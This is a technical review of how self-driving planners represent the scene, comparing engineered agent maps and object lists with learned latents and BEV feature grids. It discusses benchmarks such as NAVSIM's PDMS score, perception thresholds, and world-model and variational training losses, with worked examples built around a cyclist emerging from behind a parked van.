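# Engineered scene maps and learned latent spaces in self-driving planners, and how each holds up when the surroundings change

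## What is a planner given to plan with?

Self-driving cars measure their surroundings with cameras, and many also carry radar and lidar, a laser scanner that records distances as a cloud of points. The planner is the part of the car's software that chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds, then chooses again a fraction of a second later. Its input is a representation, a description of the scene that other software has computed from the sensor data.

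A planner can be given two kinds of description of the car's surroundings. Engineers can decide beforehand what the description will contain, such as the position of every road user, the edges of the lanes and the colour of the traffic light. Alternatively, a neural network can learn its own description during training, in the form of long rows of numbers with no assigned meaning. The choice affects whether anyone can explain the car's decisions or check them against traffic rules. Many researchers also expect it to affect how well the car handles a city or weather absent from its training data. This needs testing, because neural networks usually produce the engineered kind of description too.

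### From the sensors to the steering wheel

The traditional design divides driving into four stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates where other road users will move, planning chooses the car's path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The representation carries the results of perception, and often of prediction, to the planner.

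*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), attributes this pipeline's weakness to the boundaries between its modules. Engineers may tune a detector to a detection score that has little to do with planning, and each module loses some of what the sensors recorded when it passes its output to the next. One response is an end-to-end planner, which is trained so that error in the planned path can adjust every network from the sensors onward.

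"End-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and a planner trained this way can still contain an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of boxes. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential end-to-end systems keep lane lines, object tokens or occupancy maps inside them, although the name misleadingly suggests that they have no intermediate description at all.

An engineered representation is a scene description whose fields people chose and named. A learned latent is a vector, a set of tokens (short vectors that a network processes as units) or a grid of features that a trained network produces, and its dimensions have no assigned meaning. In *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues (2019) ordered planner inputs by abstraction, from raw sensor data through named features and occupancy grids to latents. They noted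 that people may be unable to understand a latent, but that the compression may capture patterns a programmer would miss. In *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) describe a similar trade-off, in which engineers can verify and calibrate an explicit state, while a latent supports generation and reasoning but is hard to audit.

Papers use the word "latent" inconsistently. Ilievski and colleagues also apply it to a pedestrian's or driver's intention, which is hidden from the sensors but which people can name. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists occupancy grids under "latent representations", although a person decided what an occupied cell means. The useful test for telling engineered representations from learned ones is whether someone defined what a given number means before training began.

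### One scene in two forms

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) along a street with a van parked at the right-hand kerb, 20 m ahead. A cyclist is emerging from behind the van and starting to cross the road. The front half-metre of the bicycle is already in view. As an engineered representation, with invented but realistic numbers, the scene might look like this:

| Object | Class | Metres ahead | Metres to the left | Heading | Speed (m/s) | Length × width (m) |
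|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own car | car | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0° | 10.0 | 4.6 × 2.0 |
| Van | vehicle | 20.0 | −2.6 | 0° | 0.0 | 5.5 × 2.0 |
| Cyclist | bicycle | 23.5 | −2.0 | 90° | 1.5 | 1.8 × 0.6 |

A full description would add the lane edges as lines and the state of any signal. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) gives the same position, heading, size and velocity fields for the vehicle tracks in its driving dataset, nuPlan. A few lines of arithmetic on these fields can reveal the danger. At 1.5 m/s, the bicycle needs about 2.6 seconds to clear the strip of road the car will cover, and the car, at its present speed, arrives in about 2.1 seconds.

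As a learned latent, the same moment might be

(0.41, −1.27, 0.08, 2.33, …, −0.56)

with several hundred entries. No entry stands for "bicycle" or "1.5 m/s". The cyclist's speed may well be recoverable from the vector, but perhaps only from a combination of many entries, and nobody can read it off by looking. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives real dimensions for VAD, an end-to-end planner. VAD's planning latent has 512 numbers, half of them for the car's relation to other road users and half for its relation to the map. Alongside it the audit used 24 numbers that do have names: three for the driving command, nine for the car's own state and twelve for the six points of the planned path.

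### Between the list and the vector

Most systems lie somewhere between these two forms, and the cyclist's row in the table changes character step by step along the way.

The table is one form of agent map, an engineered top-down representation of road users and the road. Engineers can store an agent map as a list of objects and lines (a vector map, though "vector" here has a different meaning than it does for the latent) or draw it as an image, called a raster. The planner in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a raster of 768 × 768 pixels, each 0.25 m across. Its four channels show obstacles, the drivable area, the car's route, and the places where the car may have to stop. The cyclist would appear in this raster as a patch of about seven pixels by two, 94 pixels ahead of the car, with a brightness proportional to speed. None of the four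 channels records the object's class, so the raster doesn't identify it as a bicycle, but every pixel value still has a documented meaning.

An occupancy grid stores the probability that an obstacle fills each cell. The simplest version doesn't label objects, so a van and a cyclist differ only in which cells they fill, but it can represent things that don't fit a bounding box. Three-dimensional versions also record height, and some grids add object class and motion to each cell.

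The BEV (bird's-eye view) feature grid has no named objects. *BEVFormer* (2022), whose network many later planners use, divides a square of 102.4 m around the car into 200 × 200 cells of 0.512 m. Each cell holds 256 numbers, which makes more than ten million in the whole grid. The cyclist's centre falls in the 46th cell ahead of the car and the fourth to the right. An engineer can identify that cell but can't directly tell what its 256 numbers stand for. *SceneMiner* (2026) also uses 256 numbers per cell but has only 50 × 50 cells, each about two metres wide, so a single cell would cover half of the cyclist and a corner of the van.

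BEV feature grids are easy to confuse with agent maps, since both are grids seen from above and papers call both "BEV representations". A BEV feature grid is a learned latent. People engineer its layout by deciding which patch of road each cell covers, but training alone determines the contents. Figures add to the confusion, because a legible bird's-eye picture is often the output of another network. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, shows readable street plans that a decoder produced from the latent state.

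An auxiliary decoder is a network head that turns a latent into boxes, lanes or a labelled map, whether or not the planner uses the result. In *LaRa* (2022), a small convolutional network converts a 256-channel bird's-eye grid into a single-channel map that marks each cell yes or no for the kind of object in question. Guan and colleagues distinguish two uses of decoders. Some are used only during training, where the demand for correct boxes or lanes shapes the latent, and engineers remove them before the car drives. Others keep running on the road, where their output can support debugging and safety monitoring, but running them adds some delay. Even then, a correct box around a cyclist does not prove that the planner used it, since the planner may compute the path from the latent without using the box.

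At the far end, the planning head takes the latent directly, with no step that converts it into a readable form. World4Drive, as Guan and colleagues describe it, is near this end. It ranks candidate paths using a latent world model, a network that predicts how the latent will change, and it trains without hand-made labels for objects or lanes.

### How planners learn

Engineers can write a planner's rules by hand, but learned planners mostly come from imitation learning, in which a network adjusts its weights until its output matches what a human or expert driver did in the same situation. Recordings of human driving are plentiful, so the method is easy to scale. Its known weakness is that small errors accumulate. A car that drifts slightly from the human's line enters situations that the recordings rarely contain, where its next error is likely to be larger. This is one kind of distribution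 shift, a difference between training data and the data encountered in use. New cities, weather and sensors cause other kinds. In reinforcement learning, the planner instead acts, receives a numerical reward for progress and a penalty for collisions, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Because this works by trial and error, it needs a simulator, which may itself be learned. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes Think2Drive, which practises inside a latent world model and so doesn't have to render every imagined scene as images. Imitation learning and reinforcement learning both work with either kind of representation.

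### How researchers score a planner

Open-loop testing compares a plan with what a human driver did, usually as the distance in metres between the two paths, without letting the plan move the car. Closed-loop testing lets the plan control the car, in simulation or on the road, and scores the result. An open-loop test is fast and can use real sensor data, but a planner that safely stops for a cyclist will score badly if the human driver swerved instead, and the test cannot measure how well the planner recovers from a mistake.

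Most published numbers come from four resources. One is nuScenes, a dataset of real drives in Boston and Singapore that was made for perception research and is also used for open-loop tests of planners. The benchmark paper *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios involve trivial straight driving. A small network given only the car's own motion, and no sensor data, matched the best path errors then published on nuScenes. Low error on the dataset is therefore weak evidence of driving ability.

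nuPlan holds 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with sensor data for 128 of them, and comes with a closed-loop simulator. The other vehicles in the simulator either replay their recorded motion or follow a simple car-following rule that lets them react. Planners in this simulator normally receive the recorded object tracks and an accurate map. That is privileged input, ground-truth scene information that a real car would have to perceive for itself, and it flatters any planner built on an agent map.

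CARLA is a fully closed-loop simulator, meaning that the planner's actions affect the situations it faces next, but its computer-generated sensor images differ visibly from real ones. Bench2Drive, a test suite that runs in CARLA, has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of interactive scenario (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). Its main measures are a success rate, which is the share of routes the car finishes in time without a violation, and a driving score, which combines route completion with penalties (*DriveDPO*, 2025).

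NAVSIM stands between the open-loop and closed-loop methods. It takes real sensor data from a reduced version of nuPlan, asks the planner once for a four-second path, moves a simulated car along that path and computes the Predictive Driver Model Score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5(EP + TTC) + 2C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a fraction of what a rule-based planner with privileged input could safely have covered. TTC, time to collision, drops from 1 to 0 if at any moment the car would hit something within a set time by continuing at the same speed and heading. C, comfort, is based on acceleration and jerk.

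If the car brakes early and smoothly for the cyclist and covers 60% of the reference distance, then NC, DAC, TTC and C are all 1 and EP is 0.6. The score is (5 × 1.6 + 2) / 12 = 0.83, which papers report as 83. If the car brakes later and avoids the cyclist but breaches the time-to-collision limit, TTC is 0 and the score falls to (5 × 0.6 + 2) / 12 = 0.42. If it hits the cyclist, the score is zero regardless of the other terms.

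The formula applies to one scene at a time, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to the averaged columns in a results table. For TransFuser, an end-to-end planner that combines camera and lidar data, the *NAVSIM* paper reports a PDMS of 84.0, but applying the formula to TransFuser's average sub-scores gives 80.1. The gap is probably because failures occur together. A scene with a collision tends to fail on time to collision as well, so multiplying the averages counts the same bad scene twice.

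On the NAVSIM test set, a car that holds its speed and direction scores 20.6, a network with no sensor data scores 65.6, and the recorded human drivers score 94.8. The 2024 baselines are no longer near the top. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a planner trained with additional simulated data, 0.2 points below the human score.

The other road users in NAVSIM replay their recorded motion and do not react to the car, so a recorded cyclist will ride into the path of a car that a real cyclist would have stopped for. The planner is also queried only once. If it receives its images half a second earlier, while the van still hides the bicycle, it cannot revise its plan within the four seconds. Some papers, including *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026), nonetheless call the benchmark closed-loop.

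There is fair evidence that the score is still informative. The *NAVSIM* paper compared 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in nuPlan's simulator and found that PDMS tracked their closed-loop scores better than path error did. Those planners had privileged input, however, so the comparison does not cover perception errors. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes a second version of the benchmark, which adds a follow-up stage with synthetic images from positions near the end of the first plan. This version also includes further terms, such as traffic-light compliance, and its scores are therefore not comparable with PDMS.

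Karnchanachari and colleagues left heavy rain and night driving out of nuPlan because these conditions would have degraded their automatic labelling. NAVSIM draws its scenes from the same recordings, so a standard PDMS gives no evidence of how well a planner drives at night or in heavy rain.

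## How is an engineered agent map built, and what does it leave out?

A car's software rebuilds its agent map many times a second. It detects objects in the sensor data, places them in a common frame of reference, links them over time, and matches them to a stored road map. Then it outputs the result as an image or a list. Information can be lost at every step, and the planner, which comes last, cannot recover it.

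### From sensor data to a tracked cyclist

A neural network first turns lidar points or camera images into boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, only the front half-metre of the bicycle is visible past the parked van, so the network has to estimate the rest of the box from the bicycles in its training data.

Because the car is moving, the software has to correct for the car's motion before it can compare detections from different moments. Suppose two lidar sweeps 0.2 seconds apart place the cyclist 25.5 m and then 23.5 m ahead. The car itself covered those 2 m, but without the correction the cyclist would seem to be approaching at 10 m/s. The correction leaves only a sideways movement of 0.3 m, which gives the cyclist's true speed of 1.5 m/s. A tracker does this for every object and matches new detections to earlier ones. If it confuses two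 neighbouring objects, it calculates the wrong speed for both.

Lane edges, stop lines and speed limits usually come from a map made in advance. To use the map, the car must estimate its position and heading on it, and any error in that estimate shifts the whole mapped road relative to the detected objects. A heading error of one degree shifts the lane by about 0.4 m at the cyclist's distance.

Datasets for training planners often contain better agent maps than a car could produce while driving. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues labelled recordings afterwards, so their tracker could use later detections as well as earlier ones. Such a tracker can use a clear view of a bicycle to correct its box from a second earlier, when a van still hid most of the bicycle. They also inferred the colour of traffic lights from the movement of vehicles. The software marked a light green if vehicles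 were crossing the junction in the direction it controls, and red if they were slowing or waiting in front of it. The method can't label a light when there is no traffic in its lane.

### The map as an image

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a Waymo planner that takes seven kinds of top-down image as input. Each is 400 × 400 pixels at 0.2 m per pixel, with the car at a fixed position that leaves 64 m of ground visible ahead.

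| Input | What the image shows | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs, in three colour channels | Stored map |
| Traffic lights | Lane centres shaded by the state of the light, over the past second | Perception |
| Speed limit | Lane centres shaded in proportion to the limit | Stored map |
| Route | The road the car intends to follow | Navigation |
| Current agent box | The car's own outline | Car's own position |
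| Dynamic objects | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes, over the past second | Perception |
| Past agent poses | The car's positions over the past eight seconds, as a trail of points | Car's own record |

The cyclist would be a box of nine pixels by three, about 118 pixels ahead of the car. No single image shows the cyclist's speed, so the network must estimate it from how far the box moves between images 0.2 seconds apart. The cyclist moves one and a half pixels in that time. If boxes are drawn in whole pixels, any one pair of images would give a speed of either 1 or 2 m/s, so the network needs the longer sequence for a better estimate.

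Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Motion Planner for Urban Driving via Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, describe a similar raster from Horizon Robotics. It has the same resolution and shows two seconds of other road users' movement, but the planner receives the traffic-light state and the car's speed separately. The raster can come from a stored high-definition map or from camera perception. They used the map in their experiments so that the inputs would not interfere with their study of planning.

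### The map as a list

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) replaces the images with a short list of objects. The planner runs in the CARLA simulator and receives six fields for each vehicle within 30 m: speed, distance ahead, distance to the side, orientation, width and length. The parked van would be (0.0, 20.0, −2.6, 0°, 2.0, 5.5). Two more boxes describe the route and give their order along it instead of a speed. A separate value records whether the next traffic light is red or green. UrbanDriver, a planner that Karnchanachari and colleagues tested on nuPlan, also receives the road map in vector form. It summarises each road user and map element separately, then produces a path using attention, which weighs every item against the others.

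A list keeps positions as exact numbers, whereas a raster rounds them to pixels but stays the same size however crowded the street is. To test how much the format matters, Renz and colleagues built PlanCNN, which receives PlanT's information as a three-channel image of vehicles, speeds and route. In CARLA, PlanCNN reached a driving score of 77.5 and PlanT 81.4. PlanT's results varied by about 6.5 points either way, so this is weak evidence for lists. PlanT had a clearer advantage in computing time, and they report that it was 5.3 times faster than an equivalent planner using images.

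The map's contents probably matter more than its format. AIM-BEV, an older raster planner, scored only 45.1 despite having a detailed road map. Its field of view was less suitable than PlanCNN's, but its training also differed. Renz and colleagues conclude that a planner most needs its route, a view in all directions and the speeds of other vehicles. In nuPlan's comparison, a vector planner also beat a raster one, but the networks differed in more than their input.

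### What has no field

None of the fields above can record that the cyclist has raised an arm to signal, that the cyclist is looking straight at the car, or that the road is wet. The planner receives the same numbers with or without the signal until the cyclist's speed or heading changes.

The omissions in an agent map often reflect what mattered when engineers designed the format. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) revised PlanT for a harder set of CARLA tests. The original had no input for pedestrians or stop signs, but this gap hardly affected its results in the older tests. The new version added pedestrians, static objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights as object classes, along with the speed limit and a coarse image of the road.

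PlanT 2.0 still had no field for fences. In one scenario, oncoming vehicles stray into the car's lane on a rural road with a fence along the right-hand side. The rule-based expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates accounts for the fence and leaves oncoming traffic less room. Without that information, PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit the fence. Its road image, at 0.5 m per pixel, is too coarse to show a fence accurately. Listing fences as objects would add a lot of computation, because the planner compares every object with every other, so doubling the objects roughly quadruples the comparisons.

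Gerstenecker and colleagues also left out pedestrians who are standing still. In the simulator, a pedestrian may wait for the car to approach before crossing while the planner waits for the pedestrian to cross, so neither moves. Leaving the pedestrian out ends the deadlock. On a real street, the same rule would leave out someone standing at the kerb who is about to step out.

Some obstacles don't belong to any class the engineers thought of. *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists overturned vehicles, gravel on the road and two-section trailers as obstacles that object detectors tend to miss or box badly. nuPlan's "generic object" class helps with part of this problem, but the detector must still recognise that an object is there.

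More fields don't always make a better planner. A network that receives the car's past motion can learn to continue whatever the car was already doing. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a planner that stops at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. This works on recordings of human drivers but fails when the planner is in control. To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of the training examples. Gerstenecker and colleagues left out the car's current speed for a similar reason, after including it made driving worse overall in preliminary tests.

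### What a threshold deletes

Suppose the detector gives the half-hidden cyclist a confidence of 0.45, and the software keeps only detections above 0.5. The cyclist is then missing from the agent map, and the planner receives the same description as it would for an empty road. If the score rises to 0.55 in the next sweep, the cyclist appears suddenly. Many trackers also wait for several detections in a row before they report a new object. At ten sweeps a second, waiting for two more detections takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 2 m.

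But a lower threshold lets through more false detections. If the scores are accurate, 45 of every 100 detections at 0.45 are real objects. Deleting all 100 hides those 45 from the planner, while keeping them all makes the car brake for 55 objects that don't exist. A planner that received the score itself could choose something in between, such as easing off slightly until the next sweep. With a threshold, each detection is kept or deleted before it reaches the planner, by software that doesn't account for the car's speed or how much room it has to stop.

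The map also leaves out anything beyond its range. ChauffeurNet's images extend 40 m to each side, and a car approaching on a side road at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers that distance in two seconds. Bansal and colleagues say this limited view makes some manoeuvres difficult, including merging at T-junctions.

Engineers usually drop uncertainty at this interface because doing so makes the planner simpler to build. Hand-written rules are easier to apply to an object that is definitely there. Learned planners often train on simulator data or carefully labelled recordings, in which nearly every object is certain, so they have few examples of doubtful detections to learn from. Sometimes the drawing itself removes the uncertainty. ChauffeurNet draws green lights and lights of unknown state in the same shade of grey, so the planner cannot distinguish a confirmed green light from one that perception failed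 to read. Bansal and colleagues note that their format can take additional light states without changing the network, so "unknown" could have had its own shade.

The simplest way to pass uncertainty on is to add the confidence score to the list as another field, or to draw doubtful objects more faintly. Shi and colleagues describe another way, using occupancy grids that mark each cell as free, occupied or unobserved. The space behind the parked van would then be marked unobserved, and a planner could slow down for it before any cyclist came into view. These grids can also show the gravel and overturned vehicles that detectors miss, but they take more computing power and their training labels are harder to produce.

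### How much do perception errors cost?

Karnchanachari and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the position, orientation and dimensions of each road user in nuPlan's tracks. They based the size of these errors on the differences between their offline labels and a live perception system's detections. They then ran UrbanDriver in closed-loop simulation with other vehicles that react to the car. They also trained a second version, UrbanDriverOnline, on noisy data.

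| Tracks during the test | UrbanDriver | UrbanDriverOnline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| With added noise | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Noise lowered the standard planner's score by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than the drop when the same kind of planner trained only in Las Vegas and drove in other cities. Training on noisy data reduced the drop from noise to 0.01, but the resulting planner scored lower than the one trained on clean data, both with clean input and with noisy input, where the gap was 0.05. Karnchanachari and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of high-quality labels.

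The experiment probably understates how much real perception errors reduce performance, since it only involved moving, turning and resizing objects already in the map. The paper doesn't mention deleting objects or adding false ones, and a missing cyclist is a more serious error than one drawn 20 cm out of place. Renz and colleagues' results in the CARLA simulator suggest a larger drop. PlanT's driving score fell from 81.4 with exact information from the simulator to 57.7 when a perception network supplied the objects from camera and lidar data. The network also had to predict the route, so errors about other vehicles don't explain the whole 24-point drop. The system still scored about ten points more than TransFuser, which uses the same types of sensor.

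Poor perception can also affect the data a planner learns from. Chen, Platinsky and colleagues (2021) asked in *What data do we need for training an AV motion planner?* whether training recordings must come from cars with the expensive sensors of an autonomous vehicle (AV). They started with up to 1,000 hours of high-quality tracks from Lyft's test fleet and simulated cheaper sensors by deleting road users beyond a set distance or outside a set field of view. Their planner used a raster much like ChauffeurNet's.

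The amount of training data mattered more than its quality. A planner trained on 100 hours of tracks with a 40 m range and a 270° view did better than one trained on 10 hours of full-quality tracks. After a short second round of training on 10 hours of full-quality data, the first planner came close to one trained on 100 hours of such data. Most of the benefit from better sensors came from extending the range from 20 to 40 m and the view from 70° to 130°.

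The average path error rose by only about 1 cm in the noisiest condition, where Chen and colleagues shifted boxes until they overlapped their true positions by only a tenth of the combined area. For a car 4.6 m long, that means a shift of about 3.8 m if the box moves straight along the car's length. But the planner only predicted 1.2 seconds ahead, too short for most mistakes to grow large. The noise was also only in the training data, and the tests of range, view and box errors used full-quality tracks. The results therefore support collecting training data with cheap sensors, but they don't show that a planner can drive safely with them.

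### What the format gives in return

Because every field has a known meaning, engineers can change a scene and know exactly what they changed. Bansal and colleagues used this to create situations missing from their recordings. They moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60° in the middle of a recorded path, fitted a smooth path back to the original, and drew new input images to match. With camera data, they would have needed photographs from positions the car had never been in.

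Adding the altered paths to the training data had a large effect in simulation. The planner started off-centre on the approach to a bend in 20 different ways. It never recovered when trained without the altered paths, but training with them let it recover in the half of the cases with lower starting speeds. The final version recovered in all 20. Its training also included penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and reduced the influence of pure imitation.

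Edited scenes can also show what a planner responds to. Bansal and colleagues removed stop signs from 20 simulated scenes and other vehicles from another 20, and the planner behaved correctly with and without them every time. Chen and colleagues removed one road user at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. Most road users that strongly influenced the path were within 40 m, which helps explain why a longer sensor range added so little.

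Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 reacted wrongly to several changes in the scene. When they moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite one, the planner still swerved as if the obstacle were in front of it. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign standing in the lane, it failed to react. When they turned the car by 10–15°, as though it had already begun to overtake, the planned speed jumped despite oncoming traffic. The expert in the training data pulled out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to associate the car's angle with being safe to go.

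The planner had exact positions for the roadworks and the oncoming cars in these tests, so perception errors can't explain the mistakes. According to *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), PlanT 2.0 converts its named fields into vectors of 512 numbers and mixes them through eight layers before it produces a path. So even a planner with an engineered input does most of its computation in a learned latent space.

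## How is a learned latent trained, and what ends up in it?

Engineers shape a learned latent by choosing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, rather than by specifying the latent's fields. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, so the latent comes to hold whatever information helps reduce it. Other details may survive by accident, but training does nothing to preserve them.

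### How a planning error reaches the camera network

In an end-to-end planner, an encoder turns the camera images into a latent V. A planning head turns V into a path W, usually a handful of future positions called waypoints. The loss L compares W with the path the human driver took. For every weight θ in the encoder, the training software then calculates how L would change if that weight changed slightly:

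∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂W × ∂W/∂V × ∂V/∂θ

From left to right, the factors measure how the path affects the loss L, how the latent affects the path, and how the weight affects the latent. Their product is the gradient, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L.

Suppose the cyclist behind the van raises an arm to signal, and drivers in the recordings tend to slow down when they see this. A planner that misses the signal will plan to go too fast, and the gradient will push the encoder's weights towards responding to raised arms. No engineer has to think of arm signals or add a field for them, but the cue must appear often enough in the recordings and change what drivers do.

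An agent map usually prevents the planning error from correcting the detector, because the gradient through the detector's threshold is zero. If the threshold is 0.5, a weight change that raises a cyclist's score from 0.45 to 0.46 leaves the map unchanged.

### Supervising the steps in between

Engineers can also train the latent on tasks they consider necessary for driving. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue that training on the path alone gives inadequate safety guarantees and interpretability, especially in busy city traffic. They also train their planner, UniAD, on detection, tracking, mapping, and predicting where road users will move and which space they will occupy.

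UniAD's modules communicate through queries, vectors that each use attention to gather information about one object or map element. A conventional motion predictor receives finished boxes and a stored map. UniAD's predictor receives the queries for road users and map elements, along with the whole BEV feature grid, as Hu and colleagues explain in their supplement. The queries and grid can give the next module details that a box omits, such as the cyclist's raised arm.

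Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, avoid the dense rasters of earlier planners because these take a lot of computation and lose the distinction between individual objects. VAD uses one set of queries for road users and another for the map, and its planning head draws on both. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*, reuse this design. Without the term they add themselves, their loss is

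L = L_waypoint + L_agent + L_map

L_waypoint is the error in the car's own planned path, L_agent the error in the predicted paths of other road users, and L_map the error in the lanes and road edges. As in VAD, training has two stages. The network first makes 48 passes through the data with only L_agent and L_map, then 12 more with L_waypoint added. The latent therefore already holds information about the labelled road users and lanes before L_waypoint can affect it.

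Jiang and colleagues report that VAD has a 29% lower collision rate than before and runs 2.5 times as fast. The collision comparison is evidently with UniAD, which had a rate of 0.31% on nuScenes, against 0.22% for VAD. These are open-loop results, and the review *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD's developers had not demonstrated it in a closed-loop test either.

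### Predicting the next latent

Labels for boxes and lanes are expensive. Li and colleagues' method, LAW, adds a training signal that needs none. The encoder computes a latent from the current images, and the planner computes a path from it. A latent world model receives both and predicts the latent for half a second later. During training, the encoder also processes the images actually recorded at that moment, which gives the correct answer. The added loss is the average distance between the N predicted vectors v̂ and the N real ones v:

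L_latent = (1/N) × Σ ‖v̂ᵢ − vᵢ‖

This prediction requires the latent to contain motion as well as position. The world model also needs the planned path, because how the scene will look depends on what the car does. If the car holds its speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist will be 18.5 m ahead in half a second, but if the car brakes hard, the distance will be about 19.5 m.

However, L_latent measures only how well the model predicts what the encoder has recorded. An encoder that produced the same vector for every image would bring L_latent to zero. The path loss prevents this, because identical latents can't lead to different paths, but it doesn't require the latent to describe everything in the scene. A cyclist who suddenly appears from behind a van is hard to predict, so training can lower L_latent by leaving such events out of the latent.

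Li and colleagues tested planners with and without this loss on nuScenes:

| Training signals | Average path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Path and next latent | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Path, road users and map | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| All of these | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Predicting the next latent helped planners trained with or without labels. Those trained with labels did better, though they also used a different encoder and trained for longer. When the world model did not receive the planned path, the label-free planner's error fell only to 0.68 m. Predicting 1.5 seconds ahead worked better than predicting half a second ahead, perhaps because more of the scene changes in that time. Predicting ten seconds ahead gave no benefit.

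On NAVSIM, where Li and colleagues used no perception labels, the extra loss raised PDMS from 77.5 to 84.6. The planner stayed on the drivable area in 95.4% of scenes, up from 89.4%. The closed-loop gain in CARLA was smaller. The driving score rose from 67.9 to 70.1, and each score varied by more than two points between runs.

### Compressing the scene into a probability

A variational model produces a distribution instead of a single vector. For each entry in the latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model draws the entry z at random from that distribution. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original input x from z. The loss is

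L = reconstruction error + β × KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)]

The reconstruction term penalises differences between x and the decoder's output, so it favours keeping information. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q differs from a prior p, which doesn't depend on x. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a latent entry with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to this term. An entry that doesn't vary with the input can keep μ at 0 and σ at 1, which adds nothing. An entry that encodes a precise value, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds 3.8. Encoding that value lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction term by more than β times 3.8. A larger β therefore makes the model discard more information.

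A driving model also has to follow the scene over time. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a family of state models that began with PlaNet. Each combines a deterministic memory h with a random state s. At time t, the usual loss is

L = reconstruction error of xₜ + β × KL[q(sₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ)]

The prior p is now the model's prediction from earlier states and actions, before it processes the new image xₜ. The KL term measures how much the image changes that prediction. Reducing this term makes predictions more accurate, but also discourages the state from encoding details the model could not have predicted. After training, the model can use p to generate a long sequence of future states for a planner to train on.

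The reconstruction term gives more weight to things that fill more of the image. In a 640 × 320 image with a 90° field of view, the visible half-metre of the bicycle would cover roughly 100 of the 204,800 pixels. Blurring a building could therefore add more reconstruction error than leaving out a cyclist. The planner in that paper, SEM2, uses a semantic mask to focus its state on the parts of the scene relevant to driving, which brings back some human judgement about what the latent should contain.

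A variational latent can encode paths rather than the scene. *LAP* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses one to compress the paths of the car and its neighbours. Training includes a small penalty for errors in the change from one path point to the next, which makes the rebuilt paths smoother. The planner generates its path in this latent space, but gets its information about the surroundings from an engineered list of vehicles, lanes and obstacles.

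### Does world-model training improve the latent itself?

A better driving score could come from a better latent or from a planning head that uses the same latent more effectively. *ReDrive* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by replacing the planning head.

The encoder started as V-JEPA 2, which had already been trained on general video. Its training continued on unlabeled driving video, where the network learned to predict the latents of hidden parts of each clip. In the next stage, the encoder trained on two tasks at once, planning a path and predicting the future latent given the path the human drove. The encoder's weights were then frozen, and a new planner was trained on it from scratch.

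The new planner scored a PDMS of 90.2, compared with 86.7 on an encoder that had only video pretraining. The planner trained together with the encoder scored 90.4, so almost all the improvement was in the latent.

The planning error also adjusted the encoder during that stage, so world modelling does not account for the whole 3.5-point gain. Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects in another test, which started from an encoder trained on shorter clips. PDMS was 85.7 with the encoder frozen. Letting the planning error adjust the encoder raised PDMS by 3.5 points to 89.2, and adding future prediction raised it another 0.7 points to 89.9.

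That is far less than the seven points LAW gained from predicting latents. ReDrive probably had less to gain because its encoder had already learned from video how scenes change, whereas LAW started from a conventional image network.

Pretrained features can also replace much of what labels contribute. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained planners to match their internal features to those of a large, frozen vision network. Before feature matching, TransFuser scored 83.6 with perception labels and 82.6 without them on EPDMS, the score of NAVSIM's second version. Feature matching raised the scores to 88.8–89.3 with labels and 86.4–89.1 without, depending on which of five vision networks was used.

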